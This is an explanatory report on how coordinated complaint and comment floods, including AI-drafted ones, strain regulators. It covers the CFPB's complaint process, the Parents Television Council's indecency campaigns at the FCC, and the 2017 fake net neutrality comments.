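# Coordinated Complaint Floods and the Capacity of Regulators Overseeing AI Companies

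## Complaints, comments and what regulators must do with them

Regulators learn about misconduct partly from the public. People write in to accuse a company, report what they have seen at work, or argue for or against a proposed rule, and officials sort and answer what arrives. That works as long as staff can handle the volume. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises banks, debt collectors and credit bureaus, received about 352,400 complaints in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

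A complaint flood is a rise in submissions, whatever their merit, that an authority can no longer handle by its usual procedure. Organised campaigns and fraud caused floods well before chatbots existed. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate text for chatbots, have since made it possible to draft complaints with almost no effort. Governments have also begun to have some public bodies oversee the companies that build these models, and those bodies take complaints too.

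From here on, a complaint is a submission in which someone alleges that a named company or body did something wrong and asks an authority to act. A comment is about a rule that an agency has proposed but not yet adopted, and it need not contain an accusation. A tip is information about possible wrongdoing, sent without asking the authority to settle the sender's own grievance. A whistleblower report is a tip from an insider, typically an employee.

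Authorities classify submissions differently, so their totals are hard to compare. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) counts any expression of dissatisfaction as a complaint if it concerns an identifiable entity and the consumer's own experience with a financial product. Its published totals exclude whistleblower tips and repeat complaints from one consumer about the same issue.

### The path of a complaint

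Suppose a bank charges a customer a fee he never agreed to, and he complains to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The first step after intake is triage, when the regulator decides which submissions to review fully, which to answer with a standard reply and which to close. In 2025 the CFPB sent 90% of complaints to the companies concerned, referred 3% to other regulators and found 7% not actionable. If the CFPB sends the customer's complaint to the bank, the bank will almost certainly receive it within a day.

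The bank then has 15 calendar days to answer, or 60 in total if it needs longer and sends an interim explanation. It also chooses the category under which the complaint closes: money, other relief such as a corrected account, or an explanation only. Just over half of the complaints sent to companies in 2025 ended with an explanation, and fewer than 1% with money. The bank can instead return the complaint, for instance because it suspects fraud or believes that a third party filed it without the customer's permission.

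For most complainants the matter ends there. Any investigation usually starts from a pattern of complaints. CFPB officials use complaints to watch for risks in financial markets, assess individual companies and decide where the agency should act first. A spurious complaint can do damage even if the company resolves it quickly, because it stays in the data officials use to choose their targets.

The CFPB's procedure puts much of the early work on companies, but many other authorities have to do it themselves. Atkinson (2026), a lawyer who prepares cases for British professional regulators, points out in *Growing Risks for Regulators in the Age of AI* that staff must sift every concern, however spurious, before they can dismiss or investigate it. This takes up some of the authority's regulatory capacity, meaning the staff time, expertise, money and legal powers it can use. Own-initiative investigations,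 which an authority opens without a complaint, draw on the same capacity and are easy to postpone because no complainant is waiting for a reply.

### Four kinds of flood

The most familiar kind is the sincere mass campaign, in which an organisation writes a letter and asks its supporters to send it. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, reports that about 90% of the comments on the Waters of the United States rulemaking, which concerned which waters federal pollution law should cover, came through such campaigns. Most of the sponsors were environmental groups, such as Earthjustice and the Sierra Club, and their members and supporters sent the comments using wording the groups had supplied.

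A single person can produce a flood of complaints. A mass filer, meaning a person or group that files a large share of an authority's complaints, may be a crank, but may also have learned to spot one common violation and report it each time they find it. In that case, their later complaints can be as well founded as their first.

In commercial template filing, a firm charges customers a fee to file standard text in their names, sometimes the same text for thousands of them. The leading American example is credit repair companies, which sell the removal of damaging entries from people's credit files. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accuses them and others of misusing its complaint process. The customers are real, but it is much harder to establish whether each one has read the complaint or has the grievance it describes.

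Other submissions are forged, filed in the name of a person who did not write or approve them, or who does not exist. These are usually called malattributed. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, commissioned a study of the problem. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) treats malattribution as a harm to the people whose names are used as well as a way of misleading the agency. Malattribution can also be a crime.

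In a coordinated campaign, an organiser prompts, drafts or sends the submissions. These may be sincere, paid for or forged, and a single flood can include more than one kind, so evidence of coordination does not show whether the senders mean what they say. Filtering is difficult because a rule that discards identical letters would remove most of an honest letter-writing campaign and miss a forger who varies the wording.

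### What AI changes

ACUS's formal advice to agencies, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), treats computer-generated comments as a separate class, those whose substance comes from software and not from a human. This was workable in 2021, but it fits less well now that a real customer with a real grievance can describe it to a chatbot and send in the result. The class is defined by how a text was produced, so it doesn't distinguish between the four kinds of flood, which differ in who sends the text and why, and which can all use AI-generated text.

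A campaign organiser can use an LLM to give each supporter a differently worded letter, which makes the software some agencies use to group identical or near-identical comments less effective. Someone who files many complaints can save hours of drafting, template firms can make a thousand filings look like individual accounts, and forgers can vary their wording too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now names LLMs and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, among the tools behind "duplicative and spurious submissions". ACUS had already warned that agencies struggle to tell machine text from human text.

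It is uncertain how much of the recent growth in complaints comes from AI. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum used freedom of information requests to collect three years of monthly caseloads from a dozen British complaints bodies, and found a broad upward trend. None of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role in it. He calls the evidence for a link circumstantial, though he would be surprised if there were no connection. People may also have more to complain about, or be more willing to complain.

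AI drafting does not make a complaint false. Rosenbaum cites an American study that detected LLM text in 18% of complaints to the CFPB, and he takes the American experience as a sign that the tools may especially help people who are less proficient in English. The Regulatory Review's essay *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* defends form letters on the grounds that well-funded companies pay professionals to draft their comments, so borrowed language is a poor reason to dismiss an ordinary person's. The same argument applies to chatbots, except that a chatbot may invent facts, while a paid professional will usually check them. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces information law, recently rebuked a requester for inaccurate statements that it suspected came from AI. The problem was the inaccuracy, which an official can check without knowing whether a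 person or an AI wrote the statements.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Few authorities ignore complaints and look for misconduct themselves, even though complaints are easy to manufacture. The standard explanation comes from political science. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies, which Magazinnik (2020) describes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, an MIT lecture course. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. This is direct but expensive. In fire-alarm oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to monitor agencies, such as access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, and respond when someone raises the alarm. Legislators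 prefer fire alarms because other people bear most of the cost.

The theory is about legislators overseeing agencies, but it extends easily to agencies overseeing companies. Inspections, audits and investigations that regulators open on their own initiative are patrols, and the complaint desk is a fire alarm. No regulator has the resources to inspect every bank branch.

The weakness of alarms is that the people who raise them may have their own motives. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, modeled this problem formally. In their model, a legislator must judge an agency's proposal, and can either spend resources to find out the truth directly or listen to an informed party who may be lying. She updates her beliefs using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. How much she learns from the informant depends on what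 she knows about the informant's motives.

A flood makes this kind of learning harder, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of 1,000 companies break a certain rule, and in a given year 60% of the rule-breakers and 5% of the law-abiding companies draw a complaint. Complaints are then filed against 60 guilty companies and 45 innocent ones, so a complaint raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 57%. If easy, indiscriminate filing pushes the two rates up to 80% and 50%, complaints are filed against 80 guilty companies and 450 innocent ones, and a complaint raises the probability of guilt to only 15%. More of the guilty companies draw complaints than before, but a complaint is now weak evidence of guilt. Lupia and McCubbins note that a listener can sometimes learn even from a liar, for instance when lying takes effort or carries a risk. Free drafting and anonymous filing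 remove much of that effort and risk.

Relying on complaints has another limit, even when every complainant is honest, because somebody must first notice the harm. A borrower who pays a higher rate because of a flaw in a lender's scoring formula sees only the rate. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected her. Losses of a few cents each, spread over millions of accounts, give nobody much reason to complain. Dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a safety test that an AI company skipped, have no victim to complain. Regulators learn of these through their own inspections or from insiders, and a flood of complaints takes staff away from both.

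### What American law requires

American law treats comments and complaints very differently. When an agency proposes a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies work, generally requires it to invite written comments, consider the relevant ones and explain the basis of the rule it adopts. The Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". Courts had long enforced a similar duty when reviewing whether a finished rule was arbitrary. As Levin explains in an essay for the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, *Perez* made the duty to respond a procedural requirement in its own right.

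The duty applies to the points that comments raise, and the agency is not bound by how many people raise them. The *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov, the federal website that collects comments, tells the public that commenting is not a vote and that "one well supported comment is often more influential than a thousand form letters". Practice at the Environmental Protection Agency supports this. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* compared the requests of campaigns there with the final rules on five dimensions, such as the substances covered and the compliance dates. The request matched the actual changes on all five dimensions in 19% of cases and on none in 54%.

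ACUS expressly declined to take a side in the separate dispute over whether the number of comments should carry some weight. The law review article *Should Mass Comments Count?* accepts that rulemaking is not a public vote but argues that a very large response should make officials think twice. Such a response may reveal strong public resistance, or a widespread misunderstanding, that a more systematic inquiry could then examine. Forgery weakens this argument, which assumes that the senders exist and hold the views they express.

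An agency needs to answer ten thousand copies of the same letter only once. Finding the few significant points among the comments takes more work, because an opponent can take the agency to court over any it missed. AI-generated comments with varied wording make the search longer even when they add no new argument.

Agencies have much more freedom in how they handle enforcement complaints than in how they handle public comments. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act because the states planned to execute them with drugs not approved for that use. The FDA refused, and an appeals court called the refusal an abuse of discretion. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that courts must presume they have no power to review an agency's decision not to enforce.

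Much of the reasoning concerns capacity. An agency has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether its resources are better spent elsewhere, whether it would win, and whether it has enough resources to proceed. The justices thought agencies were far better placed than judges to set those priorities. They added that an agency does not use coercive power against anyone when it declines to act, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge.

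Congress can override the presumption by writing a duty into the statute. The Supreme Court gave the example of a labour law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about a union election and must sue if there is probable cause. The Court also left open whether the presumption protects an agency whose general policy of inaction is so extreme that it amounts to abdicating its responsibilities. An agency that responded to a flood of complaints by refusing to look at any of them would come close to such a policy.

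Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption against judicial review. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce but defer to any agency with a sound reason, which would generally include having more pressing problems elsewhere. A flooded agency might therefore have to defend its triage before a judge under his approach, which it usually does not have to do under the majority's rule. Congress can still impose duties short of enforcement, as it did when it made collecting, investigating and responding to complaints one of the CFPB's primary functions.

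European privacy law is stricter. A data protection authority, the independent body that enforces that law in a country or region, must handle each complaint a person makes about the use of their data and investigate it to the extent appropriate.

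## Broadcast indecency complaints to the FCC, 2003–2006

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, does not monitor broadcasts and enforces its indecency rule only in response to documented complaints. In the early 2000s an advocacy group, the Parents Television Council (PTC), organised its members to send such complaints in bulk. Between 2002 and 2004 the FCC's indecency penalties rose from about $100,000 a year to almost $8 million.

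Stations may not air indecent material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Material is indecent if it depicts or describes sexual or excretory organs or activities in a way that is "patently offensive as measured by contemporary community standards for the broadcast medium". A complainant generally had to supply a tape, a transcript or a significant excerpt. If the FCC's Enforcement Bureau saw a possible violation, it sent the station a letter of inquiry. The FCC could then propose a fine in a notice of apparent liability and later confirm it in a forfeiture order. If the station still refused to pay, the Justice Department had to sue for the money.

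### The campaigns and the count

The PTC had 24 employees, who watched mostly prime-time television. When its executives objected to a programme, they e-mailed an alert to almost a million members, according to TVWeek's *PTC E-Mails Generate Results* (2004). Members could then send the FCC a ready-made complaint through the group's website.

In April 2003 a coalition of family groups met three of the FCC's five commissioners and gave the agency until June 30 to act. Kleder's *The FCC*, a report for one of those groups, quotes a statement in which the PTC's president, Brent Bozell, said the agency had ignored or denied "thousands upon thousands" of members' complaints. He also demanded a clear definition of indecency, larger fines and the revocation of repeat offenders' licences.

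On July 1, 2003, the FCC began counting every copy of a computer-generated complaint from a group's campaign, instead of counting all the copies as one complaint. In early 2004 it also began counting a complaint once for each FCC office that received it. Adam Thierer, a think-tank critic of indecency regulation, describes both changes in *Questions about FCC Indecency Numbers* (Technology Liberation Front, 2005). He notes that the FCC counted no other type of complaint this way, and estimates that the duplicates across offices alone could multiply the total by five to seven.

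Thierer says the PTC pressed for both changes and later boasted of the first. The demands that Kleder quotes do not mention counting, and Reason's *Data* (2006), which tells the same story, takes it from Thierer. The duplicates are better documented, because the FCC acknowledged them in a footnote to its own annual table, FCC's *Indecency Complaints and NALs*, from which these figures come:

| Year | Complaints | Programmes complained about | Notices proposing fines | Amount |
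|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 346 | 152 | 7 | $91,000 |
| 2002 | 13,922 | 389 | 7 | $99,400 |
| 2003 | 166,683 | 375 | 3 | $440,000 |
| 2004 | 1,405,419 | 314 | 12 | $7,928,080 |
| 2005 | 233,531 | 1,550 | 0 | $0 |
| 2006 (January–June) | 327,198 | 1,191 | 7 | $3,962,500 |

The amount for 2004 includes about $4.3 million from settlements with the broadcasters Clear Channel, Emmis and Viacom. TV Technology's *Indecency Complaints Rise Again* (2007) reports 520,330 complaints for all of 2006.

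The FCC's complaint totals are a poor guide to how many people objected. The number of programmes that drew complaints fell slightly from 2002 to 2004, while the number of complaints rose a hundredfold. The total for 2003 also shrank as officials revised it. FCC chairman Michael Powell told senators in February 2004 that it was more than 240,000, but an earlier edition of the table, the FCC's *Indecency Complaints and NALs* (2004), listed 202,032.

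Complaints rose abruptly in the second half of 2003. In the second quarter the FCC received 724 complaints of every kind about radio and television, according to its *Quarterly Report on Informal Consumer Inquiries and Complaints Released*. In the third quarter, the first under the new counting rule, it counted 19,920 about indecency and obscenity alone, and in the fourth it counted 146,403. TV Technology's *FCC* (2005) says the public could first complain by e-mail in the fourth quarter. The FCC cites an e-mailed complaint from April 2003, so that cannot be quite right, but filing may well have become easier. The counting rule cannot explain the whole increase either, because complaints had already risen fortyfold in 2002.

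### The 99.8% estimate

*Activists Dominate Content Complaints* (Shields, 2004), a December 2004 article in the trade magazine Mediaweek, reported that the PTC had filed 99.8% of indecency complaints in 2003. For 2004 through early October, the share was 99.9%, excluding complaints about that year's Super Bowl. The figures came from an FCC analysis dated October 1 that the magazine had obtained, and other outlets soon repeated them.

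Shields calls the figure an estimate and does not explain how officials reached it. They might have matched the wording of the e-mails, or assumed that any complaints that arrived after an alert came from the PTC. "Filed by" is also imprecise, since the group wrote the text and its members sent it.

The estimate for 2003 is plausible. Depending on which official total the analysts used, the remaining 0.2% comes to between about 330 and 480 complaints, a range that includes the 346 the FCC received in all of 2001. The figure for 2004 is harder to reconcile with other evidence. By mid-October the FCC had counted 986,088 complaints, of which more than 540,000 concerned the Super Bowl. If nearly all the rest came from PTC members, they sent about 445,000, yet TVWeek credited the group with "more than 100,000" that year. Duplicate counting could explain the gap, so the PTC's share may be about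 right even though its members sent far fewer messages than the FCC counted.

The PTC did not think the source of the complaints mattered. A reader's post on Slashdot (2004) quotes its spokeswoman, Lara Mahaney, as asking, "Why does it matter how the complaints come?" Bozell had told the FCC that it should listen to millions of Americans. *Activists Dominate Content Complaints*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, defends the PTC on the grounds that few offended viewers would bother to write unprompted, that people have every right to organise, and that filtering complaints is the FCC's job.

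Nobody seems to have accused the PTC of forging names, and its members probably did object to the programmes. But an indecency complaint also alleges something about a particular broadcast, and members could complain without having watched it.

### "Married by America"

On April 7, 2003, Fox aired an episode of "Married by America", a reality show in which strangers agreed to become engaged. The episode showed bachelor and bachelorette parties in Las Vegas, with strippers whose nudity Fox had blurred. The PTC posted instructions for sending a form complaint.

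On July 10, ten days after the coalition's deadline, the Enforcement Bureau sent a letter of inquiry to one Fox-owned station, in Tampa. Fox denied that the episode was indecent and, when pressed, listed the other stations that had carried it. Fifteen months after the letter, the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2004) proposed a fine of $7,000 for each of 169 stations, or $1,183,000 in all. According to the notice, the episode had drawn 159 complaints.

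Jeff Jarvis, a blogger, requested copies of the complaints under the Freedom of Information Act. According to his account in *The shocking truth about the FCC*, officials then admitted that they had only 90, and that the original count was higher because people had sent the same complaint to several members of staff. The 90 came from 23 people, and Jarvis counted only three who had written their own letters. Fox Broadcasting Company's *Opposition to Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2004) adds that all but four of the complaints were identical and that only one complainant claimed to have watched the show. The episode had reached 5.1 million households. Fox was fighting the fine, but its totals match those the FCC admitted.

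The response to a single broadcast can count as 159, 90 or 23 complaints, depending on the counting rule. It would count as about five under the rule the FCC used before July 2003, which counted all copies of a form letter as one complaint.

The FCC held that the number of complaints made no difference. In the *Forfeiture Order* (2008), which confirmed the fine almost five years after the broadcast, the commissioners wrote that they would investigate on the basis of "even one properly filed complaint". They had watched a tape and judged the episode for themselves, which is a fair answer to the charge that 23 people had decided what was indecent. But the complaints were still essential to the FCC's choice of this episode out of everything on American television that year, because the FCC does not look for violations itself.

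The order also reduced the penalty by dropping every station in a market from which the FCC had received no complaints. One Miami station that had already paid its $7,000 could now request a refund.

### How much the volume explains

Fines and complaints both rose sharply between 2002 and 2004, but much of the enforcement began before the surge in complaints in late 2003. In written answers to Congress, Powell (2004) listed each proposed fine with the date of the first complaint behind it. All three fines proposed in 2003 stemmed from complaints made in 2002. The largest fine of early 2004, $715,000 against Clear Channel, began with a complaint from July 2001, and the FCC proposed it five days before the Super Bowl. Powell added that more than two dozen other cases were in the final stage of investigation at the end of 2003. Pressure from the PTC may still have made these fines larger or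 sped them up.

The commissioners' views had also hardened. In April 2003, before the counting change, the FCC warned that it might revoke licences and fine stations for each indecent remark in a programme. Michael Copps, a Democrat, dissented from a $27,500 radio fine because he wanted a hearing on the station's licence. Kevin Martin, a Republican, wanted a higher fine. Kleder found Copps, Martin and a third commissioner, Jonathan Adelstein, receptive to the family groups that spring.

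On February 1, 2004, CBS viewers saw Janet Jackson's bare breast during the Super Bowl halftime show. In *Regulation of Broadcast Indecency*, a briefing for Congress, Welborn and Cohen (2005) write that two events put indecency at the top of the legislative agenda: the halftime show and the 2003 Golden Globe Awards, which included an expletive that the Enforcement Bureau at first declined to act on. Congress raised the maximum fine tenfold in June 2006. The effect of the two broadcasts is hard to separate from that of the campaigns, because people associated with the PTC had sent most of the complaints about the Golden Globes.

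In 2005, the FCC had more than 230,000 complaints but proposed no fines. Next TV's *Indecency Enforcement Actions Confirmed* reports that settlements with large broadcasters had disposed of many complaints. Officials were still preparing a batch of rulings, which the FCC issued in March 2006 under Martin, by then its chairman. The FCC had worked through hundreds of thousands of complaints about more than 50 broadcasts and proposed fines for six programmes, according to The News Media & The Law (2006). The trade press attributed the rulings' severity mainly to Martin's thinking. The PTC did not always succeed. In November 2004, the FCC denied 48 complaints from the group and others about the NBC comedy "Coupling" (FCC, 2004).

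There is better evidence that volume affected politics. When Powell gave senators the total for 2003, he called it evidence of "a dramatic rise in public concern and outrage", apparently without knowing that nearly all of it came from one group's members. Candeub, in *Shall Those Who Live by FCC Indecency Complaints Die by FCC Indecency*, argues that cultural conservatives used the complaints to display their political strength, and that politicians answered with fines to show whose side they were on. Complaint totals closely followed the campaigns. When complaints fell by about half in early 2005, the FCC attributed the fall to fewer e-mail and write-in drives. In 2009 complaints jumped from 505 in February to 179,997 in March, after a PTC alert about the cartoon "Family Guy".

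The number of complaints may also have influenced the legal test. Fox argued that the FCC came closest to explaining how it knew "community standards" in the Super Bowl case, when it cited more than 500,000 complaints. The commissioners replied in 2008 that they relied on their own experience and on constant contact with lawmakers, broadcasters, interest groups and ordinary citizens. If they did use complaints to gauge public opinion, duplicates and form letters would have badly distorted the result.

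Complaints most clearly affected the size of fines, which depended on where complainants lived. In March 2006 the FCC proposed fining each station $32,500 if it had aired an episode of the CBS drama "Without a Trace" too early in the evening and had drawn a complaint. The proposed fines totaled a record $3.6 million, which implies about 110 stations. Under this policy, a campaign with members in a hundred cities could cost a network far more than a thousand complaints from one city, even if every e-mail was identical.

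The flood also strained the FCC's complaint handling. Powell wrote that staff could not acknowledge each submission. When many people complained about one programme, the FCC had traditionally replied only to the lead complainant or organisation, but it began addressing all the complaints in one public order. Over four months in the winter of 2003–04, surges of e-mail overloaded its servers and stopped incoming mail several times, each time for less than a day. Another time, a technical fault at the sender's end delayed complaints, and FCC technicians helped deliver them.

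### The backlog and the courts

Broadcasting & Cable's *Indecency, Obscenity Complaints Down In FCC's Most Recent Accounting* reports that well over a million complaints were pending by late 2009. The backlog was partly due to volume, but broadcasters had also challenged the FCC's policy in court, and the agency had largely held back while judges decided what it could punish.

The FCC had trouble enforcing its fines. In the "Married by America" case, all the Fox-owned stations and nine others refused to pay. The Justice Department sued eight stations in April 2008, just before the five-year time limit ran out, according to Next TV's *FCC Kicks Back Fox's Married by America Appeal*. A federal appeals court threw out CBS's Super Bowl fine in 2008 and, after the Supreme Court sent the case back, did so again in 2011. In a separate case about isolated swear words, another appeals court found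 the FCC's policy unconstitutionally vague in 2010. The Supreme Court ruled for the broadcasters in that case in 2012, but only because they had not had fair notice, and it did not decide whether the policy was constitutional. The FCC then stopped trying to collect the "Married by America" fines from Fox.

Julius Genachowski, the FCC's chairman at the time, told staff to pursue only egregious cases. By 2013 they had dismissed more than a million complaints, about 70% of the backlog. In Next TV's *PTC Outraged By FCC's 'Egregious' Approach to Indecency Enforcement*, Tim Winter, by then the PTC's president, objects that the FCC had adopted the standard without notice or public comment. The FCC did ask for comments on it that year, and more than 100,000 opposed any relaxation, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *FCC Gives Broadcasters More Time to Combat Weight of Public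 Opinion* (2013). Four years later the FCC received millions of comments on net neutrality, many under the names of people who had not written them.

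## Fake comments on net neutrality, 2017

The FCC received a record of more than 22 million comments in 2017 when it asked the public whether to repeal its net neutrality rules. Nearly 18 million of them were fake. New York Attorney General Letitia James published that finding in May 2021, four years after her office began investigating.

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging others for faster delivery. The FCC adopted rules requiring it in 2015, under President Obama. Ajit Pai, President Trump's choice as chairman, proposed repealing them in the spring of 2017. The comment period closed at the end of August, and in December the commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines for repeal.

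Fake comments supported both sides of the argument. The broadband industry paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, and a 19-year-old college student in California filed more than 7.7 million against it. Arbel (2021) reports in *New York Attorney General* that investigators did not identify the source of another 1.6 million, also against repeal. The remaining comments, roughly 4 million, were mostly form letters. Michael Herz, a law professor, writes in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* that only about 800,000 of all the comments were neither form letters nor computer-generated.

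### The industry's campaign

The money came from Broadband for America, a coalition whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the main trade groups. Three of the country's largest broadband companies supplied most of it, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality Rollback* (2021). The coalition spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. The aim, according to its internal documents, was to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. In an e-mail quoted by the legal news site Law & Crime, an industry executive and former FCC chairman wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

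A lobbying firm coordinated the work. The campaign used six lead generators, which are marketing companies that collect and sell people's contact details, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). About four-fifths of the names were supposed to come from co-registration, in which a company offers people a reward for their personal information and shows them other invitations alongside the offer. People offered gift cards, sweepstakes entries, discounted children's films or free trials of male enhancement products would also see a request to join the campaign against net neutrality. The remaining names were supposed to come from ordinary online advertisements.

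Nearly every lead generator invented responses instead of getting real people to agree to send comments, which many might have done mainly for the gift card. The lead generators took names and addresses they had bought or collected months or years earlier for other purposes, and claimed that these people had joined the campaign. One comment used the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New Yorker who had died seven years earlier.

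The best-documented case is that of LCX Digital, a small advertising firm in California. Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired Media Bridge, which hired LCX. LCX claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from stolen records dumped online in 2016, as BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* explains. It took most of the rest from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. In at least three other campaigns, LCX forged all or nearly all of its consent records.

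Getting the comments to the FCC was easy. The agency had expected a large response and let organisers send comments in bulk, as a spreadsheet, to an inbox on the file-sharing site Box.com. If the spreadsheet followed the template, its contents went into the official record.

The inbox also made it possible to trace comments to their uploaders. Reporters for an earlier BuzzFeed News investigation, *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, obtained the bulk files and ran large samples of the e-mail addresses through Have I Been Pwned, which shows whether an address has appeared in a known data breach. In one group of 1.9 million comments uploaded by Media Bridge, including duplicates, 94% of the addresses belonged to victims of a single breach. No other large uploader's addresses overlapped with that breach by more than 50%. Almost all of the remaining 6% in the Media Bridge group matched comments from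 a 2016 proceeding about cable boxes.

Media Bridge denied any fraud and argued that a high match rate is a sign of validity, because most Americans appear in some breached database. That might explain a high match rate across all breaches, but not why one uploader's comments came so overwhelmingly from one breach. The details also matched too closely, including a street address with underscores instead of spaces. The attorney general's investigators later found almost the same split between stolen and recycled names.

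### The student's comments

The student combined a website that generates fake names with a disposable e-mail service, according to TidBITS's *Broadband Companies Faked 8.5 Million FCC Net Neutrality Comments* (2021), and automated the filing. Without contractors or stolen data, and for almost no money, he filed nearly as many comments as the industry's campaign.

His comments were also much easier to recognise. Futurism's *FCC Says 7.5 Million Pro-Net Neutrality Comments Were Faked* quotes an FCC spokesman who, in late 2017, described more than 7.5 million copies of one short letter, sent from about 45,000 e-mail addresses, all from a single fake-address website. These are almost certainly the student's. Each address sent about 170 comments on average, so counting the comments per address would have exposed them. Many also gave a street that does not exist in the city named.

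The industry's fake comments carried the names and addresses of real people, so checking whether the sender existed would not have caught them. Some also varied in wording. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, used clustering, which groups texts by similarity, to find 1.3 million comments that a program had built from one template by swapping words and phrases. BuzzFeed News later found the same texts in Media Bridge's uploads. These comments were often ungrammatical, but an LLM would now avoid those errors.

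Both operations fit the usual definition of malattribution, but they harmed individuals differently. The student invented the senders, while the industry's campaign attributed opinions to living people, some of whom held the opposite view, and to dead people, whose families then found the comments online.

### Who paid

New York settled with three lead generators in May 2021. Two years later it settled with three more companies, as Insurance Journal (2023) reports, and authorities in San Diego and Colorado received some of the money. The amounts below combine penalties with profits the companies had to give up.

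| Company | Fake comments on net neutrality | Settlement | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | about 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 2021 |
| Opt-Intelligence | more than 250,000 | $550,000 | 2021 |
| React2Media | about 329,000 | $150,000 | 2021 |
| LCX | about 1.5 million | $500,000 | 2023 |
| Lead ID | about 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2023 |
| Ifficient | more than 840,000, from firms it had hired | $85,000 | 2023 |

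The six companies paid a total of about $5 million, slightly more than the coalition had spent on the whole campaign. The amounts bore little relation to the number of fake comments. Opt-Intelligence paid about $2 per fake comment, while Lead ID paid two cents.

The three companies that settled in 2021 had worked on more than 100 advocacy campaigns besides net neutrality. LCX fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management in 2017 and 2018.

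The companies that funded the campaign paid no penalty. James found no evidence that they or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, so she did not find that they had broken New York law. But she criticised them for hiding the industry's role, ignoring red flags and "paying dubious vendors for volume rather than quality" (quoted in Williams, 2021, *Millions of fake comments*).

There were so many contractors between the funders and the forgers that the funders may well not have known about the forgery, and it would be hard to prove if they had. Century Strategies, a consultancy in the chain, told BuzzFeed News through its lawyer that vendors had assured it they checked every name and address against public databases. Stolen names would pass such a check because they belong to real people.

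### What the FCC did with the comments

The FCC's filing system accepted comments "in virtually any form and from any source", as the FCC (2018) told a Senate subcommittee. A commenter had to enter a name and postal address, but nobody checked them, and an e-mail address was optional. One person could file any number of comments. From 2016, the system also had an interface through which software could submit comments directly.

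The FCC's comment system failed under the load at least once, in May 2017, when the comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to defend net neutrality and the response crashed the website. FCC technicians then arranged for more server capacity and added a control that kept the site open to human visitors during heavy automated traffic. When senators asked how many staff hours the agency spent collecting and reviewing comments, it had no figure ready.

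People who found their names on comments they had not written asked the FCC to remove the comments. Fight for the Future, a group that supports net neutrality, sent a letter from 14 of these people, according to InsideSources. The FCC replied that it did not condone impersonation but could not freely delete comments from the record, because that might undermine its legal duty to respond to every significant issue. It invited the victims to file a statement saying that the original comment was not theirs.

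This reasoning has some force when a forged comment makes a real point, because the agency has to address the point no matter who wrote it. It is much weaker for millions of copies of the same sentence. The FCC could also have removed the name from a comment and kept the text.

In the repeal order, the FCC refused to let the fake comments delay its decision. It said it had not relied on comments without substance, including "thousands of identical or nearly-identical" ones, though its own spokesman had cited 7.5 million. It held that the law did not require it to verify commenters' identities. It also declined to apply its internal rules against false statements, because it feared that disputes about truthfulness would discourage people from taking part.

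Pai defended the decision in a letter to a congressman, which the FCC (2018) published. He wrote that if the agency decided by tallying comments, it would need calculators instead of commissioners. He added that verifying identities would take a "massive amount of resources".

But the FCC still cited the number of comments. The same letter called the vote the culmination of "an unprecedented level of public participation", although four in five of the comments were fake. The order also cited the total as a reason to exclude other evidence. The National Hispanic Media Coalition, an advocacy group, had asked the FCC to add consumers' complaints about their internet providers to the record, along with the providers' replies. The FCC had already released nearly 70,000 pages of this material, but it refused to add it to the record, partly because it had not verified most of the complaints and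 few of them alleged a breach of the net neutrality rules. It also pointed out that it already had more than 22 million comments about consumers' views of the rules, though it had not verified those either.

In December 2017 the FCC's general counsel refused to give New York's attorney general the server logs that might have identified the forgers, as The Hill's *FCC rejects NY AG’s probe into net neutrality comments* reports. He said the attorney general had offered no evidence that false names had affected the FCC's ability to review the record.

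### The courts

No court struck down the repeal because of the fake comments. A federal appeals court declined to throw out the whole repeal order, according to Justia's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019). The judges did cancel the part that barred states from passing their own net neutrality laws. The Benton Institute's *FCC's Net Neutrality Proceeding Too Narrow, Vague to Address Remand* explains that they also sent the order back to the FCC because the agency had failed to consider the order's effects on public safety, on access to utility poles and on Lifeline, a subsidy for poorer households.

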